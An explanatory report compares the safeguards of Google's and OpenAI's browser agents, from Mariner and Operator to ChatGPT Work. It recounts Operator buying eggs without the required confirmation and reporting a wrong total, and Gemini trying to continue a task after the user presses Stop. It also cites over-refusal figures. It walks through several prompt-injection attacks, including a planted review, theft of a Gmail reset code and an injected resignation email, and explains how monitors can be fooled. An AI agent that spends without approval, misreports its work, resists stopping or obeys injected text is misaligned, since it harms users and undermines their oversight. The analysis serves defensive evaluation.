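Google's next agent for consumers was auto browse, which Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* reported on 28 January 2026. It was initially available to paying subscribers in the United States. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, testers had used it to collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers and file expense reports.

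Auto browse brought the agent back into the user's own Chrome, where it can use any site the user has signed in to. The active-tab rule no longer applies, so the user can work in another tab, and Chrome shows a notification when a task needs them. Before the agent starts, it presents a plan for the user to check.

Google's help page for auto browse, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, separates the steps users may have to complete themselves from those they only need to approve. The table compares these steps with those for Google's other agents.

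| Action | Mariner, December 2024 | Mariner, by March 2026 | Gemini computer use, October 2026 | Auto browse, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a purchase | Confirmation; no entry of card details | Confirmation; takeover for payment details | Blocked or needs confirmation | Takeover |
| Accepting terms of service | Refused | Confirmation | Agent may not accept on its own | Takeover |
| Accepting cookies | Refused | Not documented | Takeover | Not documented |
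| Creating an account | Not documented | Not documented | Agent may not register on its own | Takeover |
| Sending a message | Not documented | Not documented | Agent may not send on its own | Confirmation |
| Signing in | Not documented | Takeover for passwords | Confirmation, in the sample instructions | Permission to use saved passwords |

Auto browse is also meant to ask the user before it submits a web form, changes their data, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information.

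Takeover is a stronger control than confirmation because the user has to go to the checkout page and press the button, with the basket and total in front of them, rather than just say yes to the agent's request. Auto browse reserves payments for takeover, which makes it stricter than the later version of Mariner and the example in Google's own security paper, where the agent could make a $400 purchase once the user had confirmed it. Auto browse also leaves terms of service to the user again.

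Google's descriptions of auto browse don't quite agree. The help page says that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over a payment. The launch post says that auto browse is designed to ask for confirmation or have the user complete the purchase. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a post for corporate customers, says that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page is probably the most accurate of the three, since it also lists what can go wrong.

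Google lists “Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission” among the possible errors. Gemini may also click the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Díaz and colleagues had earlier warned that an agent might misread a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident. The same misreading could also prevent the takeover request from appearing, because the takeover rule depends on recognising the payment step.

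According to the help page, users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and monitoring is the most important protection. Users on the AI Ultra plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and they may be reading something in another tab while Gemini works. Google is both the model developer and the system deployer, so it controls two of the places where someone could stop the purchase in the cheesecake example. It has put real safeguards in both, but it leaves users to bear the consequences of any failure.

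### How Chrome defends the agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out the browser's security design seven weeks before the launch. The post identifies prompt injection as the main new threat to browser agents and lists malicious sites, embedded advertisements and product reviews as possible sources of attack.

If a user asks Chrome to find a T-shirt and put it in the basket, a planning model reads the shop's page and proposes a click. Before Chrome carries it out, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the click serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic rejects it and sends the planner the reason, and the planner tries again. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand control back to the user.

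The critic is a monitor, and its design addresses a risk raised in the white paper, that one injected instruction might hijack both agent and monitor. Chrome's critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on the web page can't reach it directly, but it also has less information to judge the action by. It should catch an attempt to open the user's bank account during a search for T-shirts, but it may not catch a planted review that steers the agent towards a particular seller, because buying a T-shirt from that seller still looks like what the user asked for.

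Chrome also restricts where the agent can go. Browsers already keep websites apart, so a page from one site can't read the user's email on another. An agent that moves freely between sites could undo this separation by reading a message in one tab and typing it into a form in another. Parker's solution gives each task two lists of origins (roughly, website addresses). The agent may read sites on the first list, and read, click and type on sites on the second. A separate component, which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add.

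Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker explained that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the feature. Berschadski's August 2026 post describes limits on the sites an agent can use, but doesn't make clear whether Chrome has since added the separate list for reading.

A classifier also checks every page for injected instructions while the planner works, and can stop actions that result from them. Google tests the whole system with automatically generated malicious sites and tracks how often the attacks succeed, but Parker doesn't give the figure. Outside researchers can earn up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

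The safeguards for Chrome's agent match the three principles in Google's May 2025 paper fairly closely, and Parker says the team built on the company's agent security principles. Users get confirmation prompts and can take over from the agent, lists of sites limit its powers, and a work log in the tab shows each step. Chrome's history also marks the pages the agent visited. Because these safeguards came after the guidance, they are better evidence that Google followed its own advice than anything about Mariner.

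Chrome's weakest point is its check on purchases. Some of its confirmations depend on fixed rules. Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and it asks the user before letting Google Password Manager sign in, without showing the model the password. But for purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent “will try to pause”, and compares the mechanism to Google's other safety classifiers. Díaz and colleagues had said that the system should require confirmation for significant transactions, and that model judgement alone was not enough for irreversible actions. Chrome's list of sites gives some fixed protection, but on an ordinary shop's website, confirmation before a payment seems to depend largely on a model recognising the payment. This departs from Google's guidance, though understandably, since no simple rule can recognise every checkout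 button on the web.

### After Mariner

Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. In a notice on Mariner's website, quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), Google said the technology had “voyaged to other Google products” and pointed users to Gemini Agent. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that Google was moving many of Mariner's features into the Gemini API and other products.

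Kanchwala reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that auto browse had also reached India, on desktop and Android. In July 2026 Google connected it to Gemini Spark, an agent for everyday tasks. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) wrote in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark could use the customer's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, and would hand the task back to the customer for sensitive actions such as payments.

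The connection made stopping the agent more complicated. Spark can work in the user's own browser or in a remote one, which keeps running after the user closes their laptop. According to the auto browse help page, if the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Gemini stops browsing there but tries to find another way to continue the task, and may use the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click a different "Stop" in Spark's own text box. OpenAI recommended in its white paper that a shutdown should also stop anything else the agent has started. Google provides a button that does this, but a worried user could easily press the wrong one.

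On 17 November 2026, Google began letting Gemini make payments; two years earlier, Mariner would not enter card details. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes a new task mode in the Gemini app, free in six countries, with some advanced features available first in the United States. In Google's example, Gemini compared phone chargers, asked which wattage and colour the user wanted, and checked out through Google Pay. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that US card payments use Visa and Mastercard tokens in place of the card number.

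Users can set a hard spending cap in advance and get a receipt afterwards. The cap resembles the $500 limit in Google's security paper, and it may avoid the need to recognise a checkout button, because a payment service can detect each charge and its amount. A cap limits the cost of a mistaken purchase but doesn't prevent one, so an agent with a $200 cap could still spend $200 on the wrong chargers.

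## OpenAI's Operator, January 2025

Operator is the easiest of the early agents to judge by the white paper because OpenAI wrote the guidance, trained the model and hosted the browser the agent used, so no outside developer was responsible for applying the guidance.

The model, called Computer-Using Agent, combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with further training in reasoning. Like Claude, it took screenshots as input and produced clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI built several controls around it that acted at different points in a task.

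### A grocery order from start to finish

Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* gives the launch-day example of a customer planning an Italian-themed party who asks for a linguine and clams recipe. The customer might then want Operator to order the ingredients.

When Operator reaches the shop's sign-in page, it should ask the customer to take over. OpenAI trained it to do this for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. While the customer has control, Operator takes no screenshots and doesn't collect what they type. In the white paper's terms, these handovers limit what the agent may do. The customer can also take over at any other time, which makes the agent interruptible, but the launch page describes no equivalent of the white paper's procedure for cleaning up half-finished tasks.

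Takeover keeps the password from the model, but once the customer hands back the browser, the agent is signed in to the account. If the shop has saved the customer's card, the agent can spend money without reaching a form for payment details.

Next, Operator finds the linguine and clams and puts them in the basket without asking about each item. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had hijacked Claude's computer use, obtained OpenAI's standing instructions for Operator, and Willison (2025) published an excerpt in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Under these instructions, the agent is to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps like adding to a cart. This is a sensible use of the customer's attention, since it is easier to remove an item from the basket than to cancel a delivery.

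Operator should ask the customer to approve the order before placing it, as the white paper's second practice recommends. This depends on the agent recognising the final step and asking, which OpenAI describes as behaviour it trained into the model. Nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that separate software blocked the order until the customer agreed.

On email and financial sites, OpenAI requires users to supervise Operator closely in what it calls watch mode, and Operator stops if they look away. The white paper has no practice of this name, but watch mode combines its advice on letting users see what an agent is doing with its advice on time-outs. Mariner's active-tab rule was broader because it applied on every site. OpenAI doesn't list grocery shops among its examples of sensitive sites, so a user could probably leave the room while Operator filled a grocery basket.

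If the customer asked Operator to move money from a savings account to cover the bill, it should refuse. OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application. These are much more ordinary tasks than controlling weapons, the white paper's example of an action to rule out.

Throughout the task, a second model checks for signs of trouble and can pause the agent. If a seller had hidden instructions in a product description, this monitor should detect them in the screenshot. This is the stronger form of the white paper's automatic monitoring, because it can halt a task as well as warn. As Shavit and colleagues foresaw, the same text might fool both models, because the monitor reads the same screen as the agent. Chrome's critic avoids this problem because it never receives the page, but that also prevents it from detecting hidden instructions.

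Shavit and colleagues had also warned that monitoring might mean storing sensitive sessions. Whatever the reason, OpenAI could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days even if the user deleted them, according to the technology site Futurism, which cited TechCrunch.

OpenAI did least about attributability, the white paper's advice that others should be able to trace an agent to the person responsible for it. Instacart and several other companies worked with OpenAI on the launch, but ordinary websites had little information for tracing the agent to that person. According to The Decoder's *Some examples of how early users are trying to use ChatGPT's Operator*, the agent appeared to run in a virtual Chrome browser on Microsoft's servers. Website owners had no specific setting for it in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors may access. When Reddit appeared to block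 Operator, one user showed that the agent could get around the block through Bing's search results.

### The $31 eggs

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist, tested Operator within weeks of its launch. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* (2025) contains his full column, which the NZ Herald also ran, and dates the reported unauthorized purchase to 7 February 2025.

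Fowler wanted Operator to look for the lowest price on a dozen eggs with home delivery, and gave it an address. Fowler signed in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card app reported a purchase.

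Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for permission. A $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

None of the other controls could easily have made up for the missing confirmation. Takeover had worked as OpenAI intended, but Operator had no payment details to request because a card was already on file. Fowler was able to walk away, so watch mode evidently wasn't active. Buying groceries was an advertised use, so there was no reason to refuse. OpenAI designed the monitor to look for suspicious behaviour and injected instructions, and the purchase of overpriced eggs involved neither. Without the confirmation, the first effective warning came from Fowler's card company.

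Shavit and colleagues had suggested that when its instructions don't cover a situation, an agent should assume its user would prefer not to spend money. The user had asked Operator to find eggs, and an agent with that default would have stopped after finding the price. Even if providing an address, logins and permission to add eggs to a basket made the request ambiguous, the white paper advised agents to ask about ambiguous requests, and OpenAI's own rules required confirmation even for a purchase the user had plainly requested. OpenAI had also described these confirmations on Operator's launch page, so the purchase was a failure of a stated product control as well as a departure from voluntary guidance.

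OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent “occasionally doesn't send confirmations”. It said it had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user.

Even a confirmation prompt might not have shown Fowler the real price, because Operator could have used its own total of $19.68. In another test, Operator reported that Comcast offered an internet plan for $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign on the page, which listed the plan as $13 less than Fowler's current one. The white paper recommends that deployers give users enough context to understand what they are approving, and an agent that misreads the screen can't reliably provide it.

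### The figures from May 2025

On 23 May, OpenAI (2025) published a system card addendum and replaced Operator's GPT-4o model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI had given the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse, and it kept the same monitor.

| Test | GPT-4o version | o3 version | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 92% | 94% | Higher |
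| Asked before financial transactions | Not given | 100% | Higher |
| Susceptible to prompt injection, before the monitor acts | 23% | 20% | Lower |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% | Higher |
| Refused acceptable tasks (over-refusal) | 30% | 13% | Lower |
| Gave safe answers to StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 37% | 97% | Higher |

The perfect score on financial transactions is the most relevant to Fowler's egg purchase. It suggests that OpenAI fixed much of the problem, though the addendum doesn't mention the incident or give the number of transactions tested. If there were thirty, for example, an agent that generally missed almost 10 per cent of confirmations would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

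Over-refusals fell by more than half while refusals of harmful tasks rose slightly, so the new model was better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. It improved even more on StrongREJECT, an academic set of jailbreaks. The January model scored 37 per cent there, a poor result for a product on sale, though the benchmark measures how a model replies to harmful requests, not what an agent does in a browser.

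The model's susceptibility to prompt injection fell only from 23 per cent to 20 per cent. On a test of 100 attacks, that would mean three fewer successes, which could be chance. OpenAI describes the monitor as the primary defence, so the success rate against the whole product should have been lower, but the addendum gives no combined figure. The model alone was susceptible in about one case in five, which shows how much Operator relied on the monitor. OpenAI reported Operator's figures again in July, when it launched ChatGPT agent.

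### How often a confirmation goes missing

Operator's confirmation recall, the share of test actions needing approval for which it asked, was 92 per cent. Even at that rate, a missed confirmation becomes likely with regular use. Suppose someone's tasks include ten actions that need approval, such as sending emails and changing appointments. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that Operator asks all ten times is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent, so the chance of at least one missed confirmation is about 57 per cent. At 94 per cent recall, that chance is about 46 per cent.

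The misses probably aren't independent. An agent that fails to recognise the final button on one website will probably fail there again, so some users would see repeated misses and others none. In the extreme case, where the agent either asks all ten times or never asks, the chance of at least one miss would be only 8 per cent at the January recall rate, but anyone affected would see ten misses.

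The estimate also depends on real tasks resembling OpenAI's test, and OpenAI doesn't describe in the addendum how it chose the test actions. Everyday recall may be higher if OpenAI picked difficult cases, or lower if it left out confusing checkout pages like the one that hid Instacart's fees.

Most missed confirmations would do no harm, because the agent is usually about to do what the user wanted, so the risk depends as much on how often the agent errs as on how often confirmations are missed. Keegan, in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, reported that Operator made mistakes 13 per cent of the time in OpenAI's test of 100 sample tasks, including emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said that its safeguards cut the error rate by about 90 per cent. To the extent that those safeguards are confirmation prompts, the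 reduction depends on users noticing the mistake when the agent asks, and studies of approval behaviour give reason to doubt that they always do.

### Was it worth supervising?

Early reviewers mostly complained about how much attention Operator needed. Keegan expected users to spend more time supervising the agent than it would take to do the task themselves. In OpenAI's own demonstrations, Operator took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz and 146 to work out the refund on a cancelled order. A Bloomberg reporter, quoted by Futurism, said it needed a “lot of adult supervision”, and The Decoder concluded that early users couldn't trust it with important tasks without constant supervision. Yash Kumar, who worked on the product at OpenAI, told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that Operator can do a lot of things but “also fails miserably at a lot of things”.

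Futurism took the complaint further and argued that asking for approval undercuts the idea of an agent that acts for its user. This seems too strong, because approving a grocery order takes a few seconds, and the customer would still save time if the agent did everything else well. Most of the burden came from the agent's slowness and mistakes, which made people feel they had to watch the other hundred-odd steps too. The reviewers were also giving impressions from the first weeks, and none reported a timed comparison.

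The reviews show why it is hard to get the number of interruptions right. Fowler considered the constant pauses for information one of Operator's biggest limitations, and then lost $31 because it failed to pause. Futurism quoted a Reddit user who found Operator too slow but was also annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. OpenAI could have reduced the pauses by making Operator ask less often, but Operator would then have missed more of the times when it should ask.

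OpenAI also let users run several tasks at once. On the launch page, it suggested ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp. Running tasks in parallel makes a slow agent more useful, but only if the user isn't watching each one. Operator in early 2025 wasn't reliable enough to be left unwatched.

### The version for developers

In March 2025, OpenAI offered Operator's model to selected outside developers as a research preview. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that the model completed 87 per cent of WebVoyager's browser tasks but 38.1 per cent of OSWorld's tasks. OpenAI said the model was not yet highly reliable outside the browser and recommended human oversight there.

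Some of Operator's controls came with the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *computer-use-preview*, states that the model refuses many harmful tasks and is trained to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's 2025 developer guide explains that developers had to build or complete the rest.

| Control | Operator | Developer version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | OpenAI hosts it | Developer supplies it, preferably isolated |
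| Takeover | Built in | Developer builds it |
| Confirmation | Model asks the user | Model may ask; developer should add a human check |
| Watch mode | Built in | API warns about sensitive sites; developer builds the rest |
| Refusals | Trained into the model | Trained into the model |
| Injection monitor | Can pause the task | API returns a warning that the developer's program must acknowledge |

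In the guide, OpenAI said it expected the model to ask for confirmation before some important actions, but called this "not fully reliable". It discouraged developers from trusting the model with high-stakes tasks or in fully signed-in accounts, although many of the jobs people would want an agent for require an account.

The API's warnings improved on what Anthropic had offered at its launch. They covered malicious instructions in a screenshot, websites that seemed irrelevant to the task, and sensitive websites. The last two warnings worked only if the developer's program sent the page's address, which was optional.

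When a warning appeared, the developer's program had to acknowledge it before the model would continue. OpenAI told developers to let the end user review the action first, but a program could send the acknowledgement without showing anyone the warning. The warning arrived with the request for the suspicious click, and the program acknowledged it in its next request, along with a screenshot of the result. The API could therefore delay the next step, but only the developer's program could stop the click. OpenAI's sample loop carried out each action as soon as it arrived, and the guide left developers to add the check.

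Developers also missed the May 2025 improvements, because OpenAI kept the API version on GPT-4o when it moved Operator to o3. So the people with the fewest ready-made controls were using the older model, which presumably still had lower confirmation recall and was still vulnerable to jailbreaks.

That model outlasted the consumer product by a year. OpenAI began merging Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, less than six months after the launch, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 July 2026 as the developer preview's shutdown date.

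By then, OpenAI was giving developers much more detailed advice. In a 2026 version of the guide, it told them to treat confirmation as part of product design and sorted actions by how involved the user must be. Only the user should complete a password change or bypass a browser's security warning. The agent should always ask immediately before it sends a message, deletes data or confirms a financial transaction. Permission in the original request can be enough for logging in to a site or uploading a file. Some of these rules are looser than the original ones for Operator, which handed every login and CAPTCHA to the user and declined banking transactions.

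The sample code has also improved. One example in OpenAI's November 2026 guide lets the agent take screenshots and click a single control, limits it to six requests, and stops if the API raises a warning. It also checks the page again just before clicking, in case it has changed since the approval. A developer who copies this example gets a cautious agent by default, unlike one who copied the 2025 loop or Anthropic's launch demo.

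But the developer's application still controls permissions and approvals. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends letting the agent write short scripts that can combine many actions, so any check between clicks has to be inside the software that runs the script. In September 2026, OpenAI added a browser that it hosts for developers' agents, as it had once done for Operator's users (OpenAI, 2026). Developers no longer have to supply an isolated browser, but their applications still have to handle sign-in and approve the websites the agent may visit.

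## ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent as Operator's successor. It combined Operator's remote browser with deep research, a feature that reads many websites and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that many requests to Operator called for research, and that deep research couldn't click through websites or sign in to them.

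### More tools and more to steal

ChatGPT agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code. Connectors let it read from accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Users could set a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday.

OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to far more people than Operator, which had started with Pro subscribers in the United States. It first offered the agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, then added Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, according to the release notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). At its peak, the agent had about four million paying users a week, according to figures from The Information in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. That number fell below one million within months, partly because people didn't know what to use it for.

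Each new tool made a successful prompt injection potentially more harmful, because a hijacked agent can misuse whatever it has access to. In an example from the help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page tells the agent to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. The agent can already read the inbox and send the code through its browser, so the attacker doesn't need the user's password or a flaw in Gmail.

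At launch, ChatGPT agent's connectors were read-only, so the agent could reply to an email only if the user signed in through its browser. This kept a hijacked agent from deleting files through a connector but did little to prevent data theft, which requires only access to the data and a way to send it out. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's, even with the new safeguards.

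### The launch restrictions

OpenAI kept Operator's confirmation prompts, takeover and monitoring. It also described several restrictions in the system card and wrote that it "may revisit" three of them: watch mode, the terminal limits and the decision to disable memory.

As in Operator, watch mode came on in sensitive contexts, such as an email or bank account, and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. It stayed on for the rest of the task, which was sensible because an agent that picks up a malicious instruction in an inbox may not act on it until it reaches an ordinary website. But watch mode fitted awkwardly with OpenAI's phone notifications for finished tasks and scheduled reports, which are useful mainly to people who aren't watching the agent.

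The terminal could make only GET requests, which ask a server for a file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government ones. This second limit mattered because a GET request can still leak data through the address it requests, as Díaz and colleagues had warned. The limits blocked this route through the terminal, but the browser was a larger route for leaks and had no comparable limit, so preventing leaks there depended on the monitors and confirmations.

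ChatGPT's memory holds details from a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI disabled it so that an injection couldn't extract them. This was probably the most dependable of the restrictions, because no attack can make an agent reveal information it can't access. It also made the agent less convenient, since a user who had already told ChatGPT about a nut allergy would have to mention it again before the agent ordered dinner.

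OpenAI also blocked websites associated with harmful or illegal activity and trained the model to refuse bank transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods. Blocking websites was mainly a defence against misuse by users. It couldn't do much about prompt injections, because an attacker can put one in a comment on a legitimate website.

### Better than Operator at some things

The system card compares ChatGPT agent with the original Operator, based on GPT-4o, and its May 2025 update, based on o3. Each figure is the percentage of test cases in which the model did what it should.

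| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asked before a financial transaction | 100.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Asked before changing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% | Not given | Not given |
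| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisted theft of data it would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the original Operator on all three injection tests. Compared with the o3 version that Operator's users already had, it was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data.

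The last row, which OpenAI calls active data exfiltration, is the most worrying. In these tests the attacker wants data that isn't yet in the conversation, so the agent has to retrieve it, as with the reset code in Gmail. A third of these attacks succeeded against ChatGPT agent, compared with a quarter against the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI had connected its agent to people's inboxes while the underlying model was somewhat worse than Operator's at resisting the attack that inbox access makes most damaging.

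These figures overstate the risk to users, perhaps by a lot. OpenAI based the visual browser tests on scenarios from red-teaming, which were presumably harder to resist than an average malicious page. As in May, OpenAI tested the model without the product's monitors, filters, confirmation prompts and watch mode, and gave no attack success rate for the whole product.

Confirmation recall was almost the same for all three models. OpenAI considers the 91 per cent figure an underestimate because the test wrongly marked many correct confirmations as failures. The near-perfect results on critical actions matter more, since missing a confirmation for one of these could cost the user money or expose a private document.

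Those results don't make up for the drop in refusals, though. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2 per cent for the o3 version. A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop a bank transfer started by an injected instruction, but a user who asked for the transfer will approve it, even though OpenAI had decided that the agent shouldn't make such transfers at all.

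OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. The test was very small, and an agent that failed a quarter of such tasks would still have a 10 per cent chance of passing all eight (0.75⁸).

The July card's Operator figures for confirmation recall are one or two points lower than those from May, when OpenAI reported 92 per cent for the GPT-4o version and 94 per cent for the o3 version. OpenAI may have tested more recent snapshots of the models. It wrote in the system card for GPT-5.6, a later model, that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. A change in the test or its grading could also explain the drop. The figures for susceptibility to injection don't correspond either, because the May addendum gave a single rate and the July card reports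 several tests. Comparing the models within the July card is safer than comparing them across the two documents.

### Atlas and the user's own accounts

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser for Macs on 21 October. Anyone could use Atlas for ordinary browsing, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could try its agent mode in preview.

ChatGPT agent used a remote browser separate from the user's own, and the user had to sign in to each account there before the agent could use it. Atlas was meant to be people's everyday browser, so its agent could start with access to every site they were already signed in to. This saved time, but it removed the useful step of deciding whether the agent needed access to each account.

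To compensate for the risks, OpenAI limited what Atlas's agent could do. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications on the computer. According to the release notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, it also had no access to saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT memories. These limits would have made it harder for a hijacked agent to install malware, but it could still have sent an email from the user's account.

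Logged-out mode dealt with that risk more directly. The agent ignored the browser's existing cookies, so it was not signed in to anything unless the user specifically approved it. This control is strong and easy to understand, but OpenAI made it optional. Logged-out mode also ruled out much of what OpenAI advertised, such as ordering the ingredients for a dinner party through the user's own grocery account.

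The agent paused on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI gave financial institutions as its example. The July system card had named both email and banking, but the Atlas documents don't make clear whether email still counted. The omission matters because anyone can put text in front of the agent by emailing the user.

Atlas also introduced browser memories, an optional record of details from the sites a person visits. By June 2026, agent mode could draw on these memories if the user had turned them on, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Users could hide individual sites from ChatGPT and view or delete their memories, but the agent now had access to a store of personal details much like the one OpenAI had disabled in July 2025.

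Atlas did not add pages that the agent visited to the browsing history, which seems inconsistent with the white paper's advice to keep a ledger of the agent's actions. Google's Chrome does add the pages its agent visits.

### A problem OpenAI doesn't expect to solve

Security researchers found weaknesses soon after the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that several had manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that indirect prompt injection threatened every AI browser. A week after the launch, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. OpenAI didn't connect this change to the researchers' findings in its release notes, but the timing suggests they are related.

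By December, OpenAI was using its own model to attack Atlas, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacker uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection, then tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI trains the attacker through reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack works, and then trains the browser agent against the successful attacks.

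In one attack found this way, a malicious email tells the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email and sends the resignation. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but in describing the attack it doesn't say whether the agent asked. If it didn't, the injection bypassed that safeguard as well as misleading the model.

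OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because only it can read the agent's private reasoning. It found attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and it gave all Atlas users a retrained model. But it published no before-and-after attack success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is “unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’”, and compared it to scams aimed at people. It advised users to prefer logged-out mode, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. The advice is sound, but following it makes the agent less useful.

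Later test results fit this view. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. When a user typed the attack into the chat, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models failed about 0.05 per cent of the time. When the attack was in material the agent read, such as an email or web page, that model failed 3.77 per cent of the time on average, and the least vulnerable of the three failed 2.94 per cent of the time. An attacker who sent twenty different malicious emails, each with an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 54 per cent of the time. The tests differ from those of July 2025, so they don't measure how much the models had improved.

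OpenAI's most reliable protection was to switch the agent off. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that disables agent mode and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI released it to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts from June. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's warning that prompt injections can still appear in those copies or in uploaded files and distort an answer. The setting mainly makes it harder for attackers to get stolen data out. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

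### What happened to the restrictions

OpenAI kept most of the launch restrictions for nearly a year and then replaced the product. In June 2026, its help page for ChatGPT agent still listed watch mode, confirmations and blocked sites. On 9 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. The current version of the help page, *ChatGPT agent*, sends users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas would stop working on 9 August.

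| Control | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent or Atlas, June 2026 | ChatGPT Work, by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mode | On in email and bank accounts | Kept on certain sites | Not documented for the cloud browser |
| Memory | Disabled | Atlas agent could use browser memories | Not documented |
| Terminal network access | Images and certain datasets only | Not documented | Company administrators can configure it |
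| Blocked sites | Certain harmful sites | Kept; companies could request additions | Asks before each new site by default; users can block sites |
| Connected apps | Read only | Used as data sources | Can take actions |
| Signing in | Takeover | Takeover | Secure form |

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, was at first more restricted than ChatGPT agent had been. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limits it to public pages and says it can't sign in or make payments. Tasks could continue after the user left, but this seemed a reasonable trade because the agent had no way to sign in to an account and take money from it.

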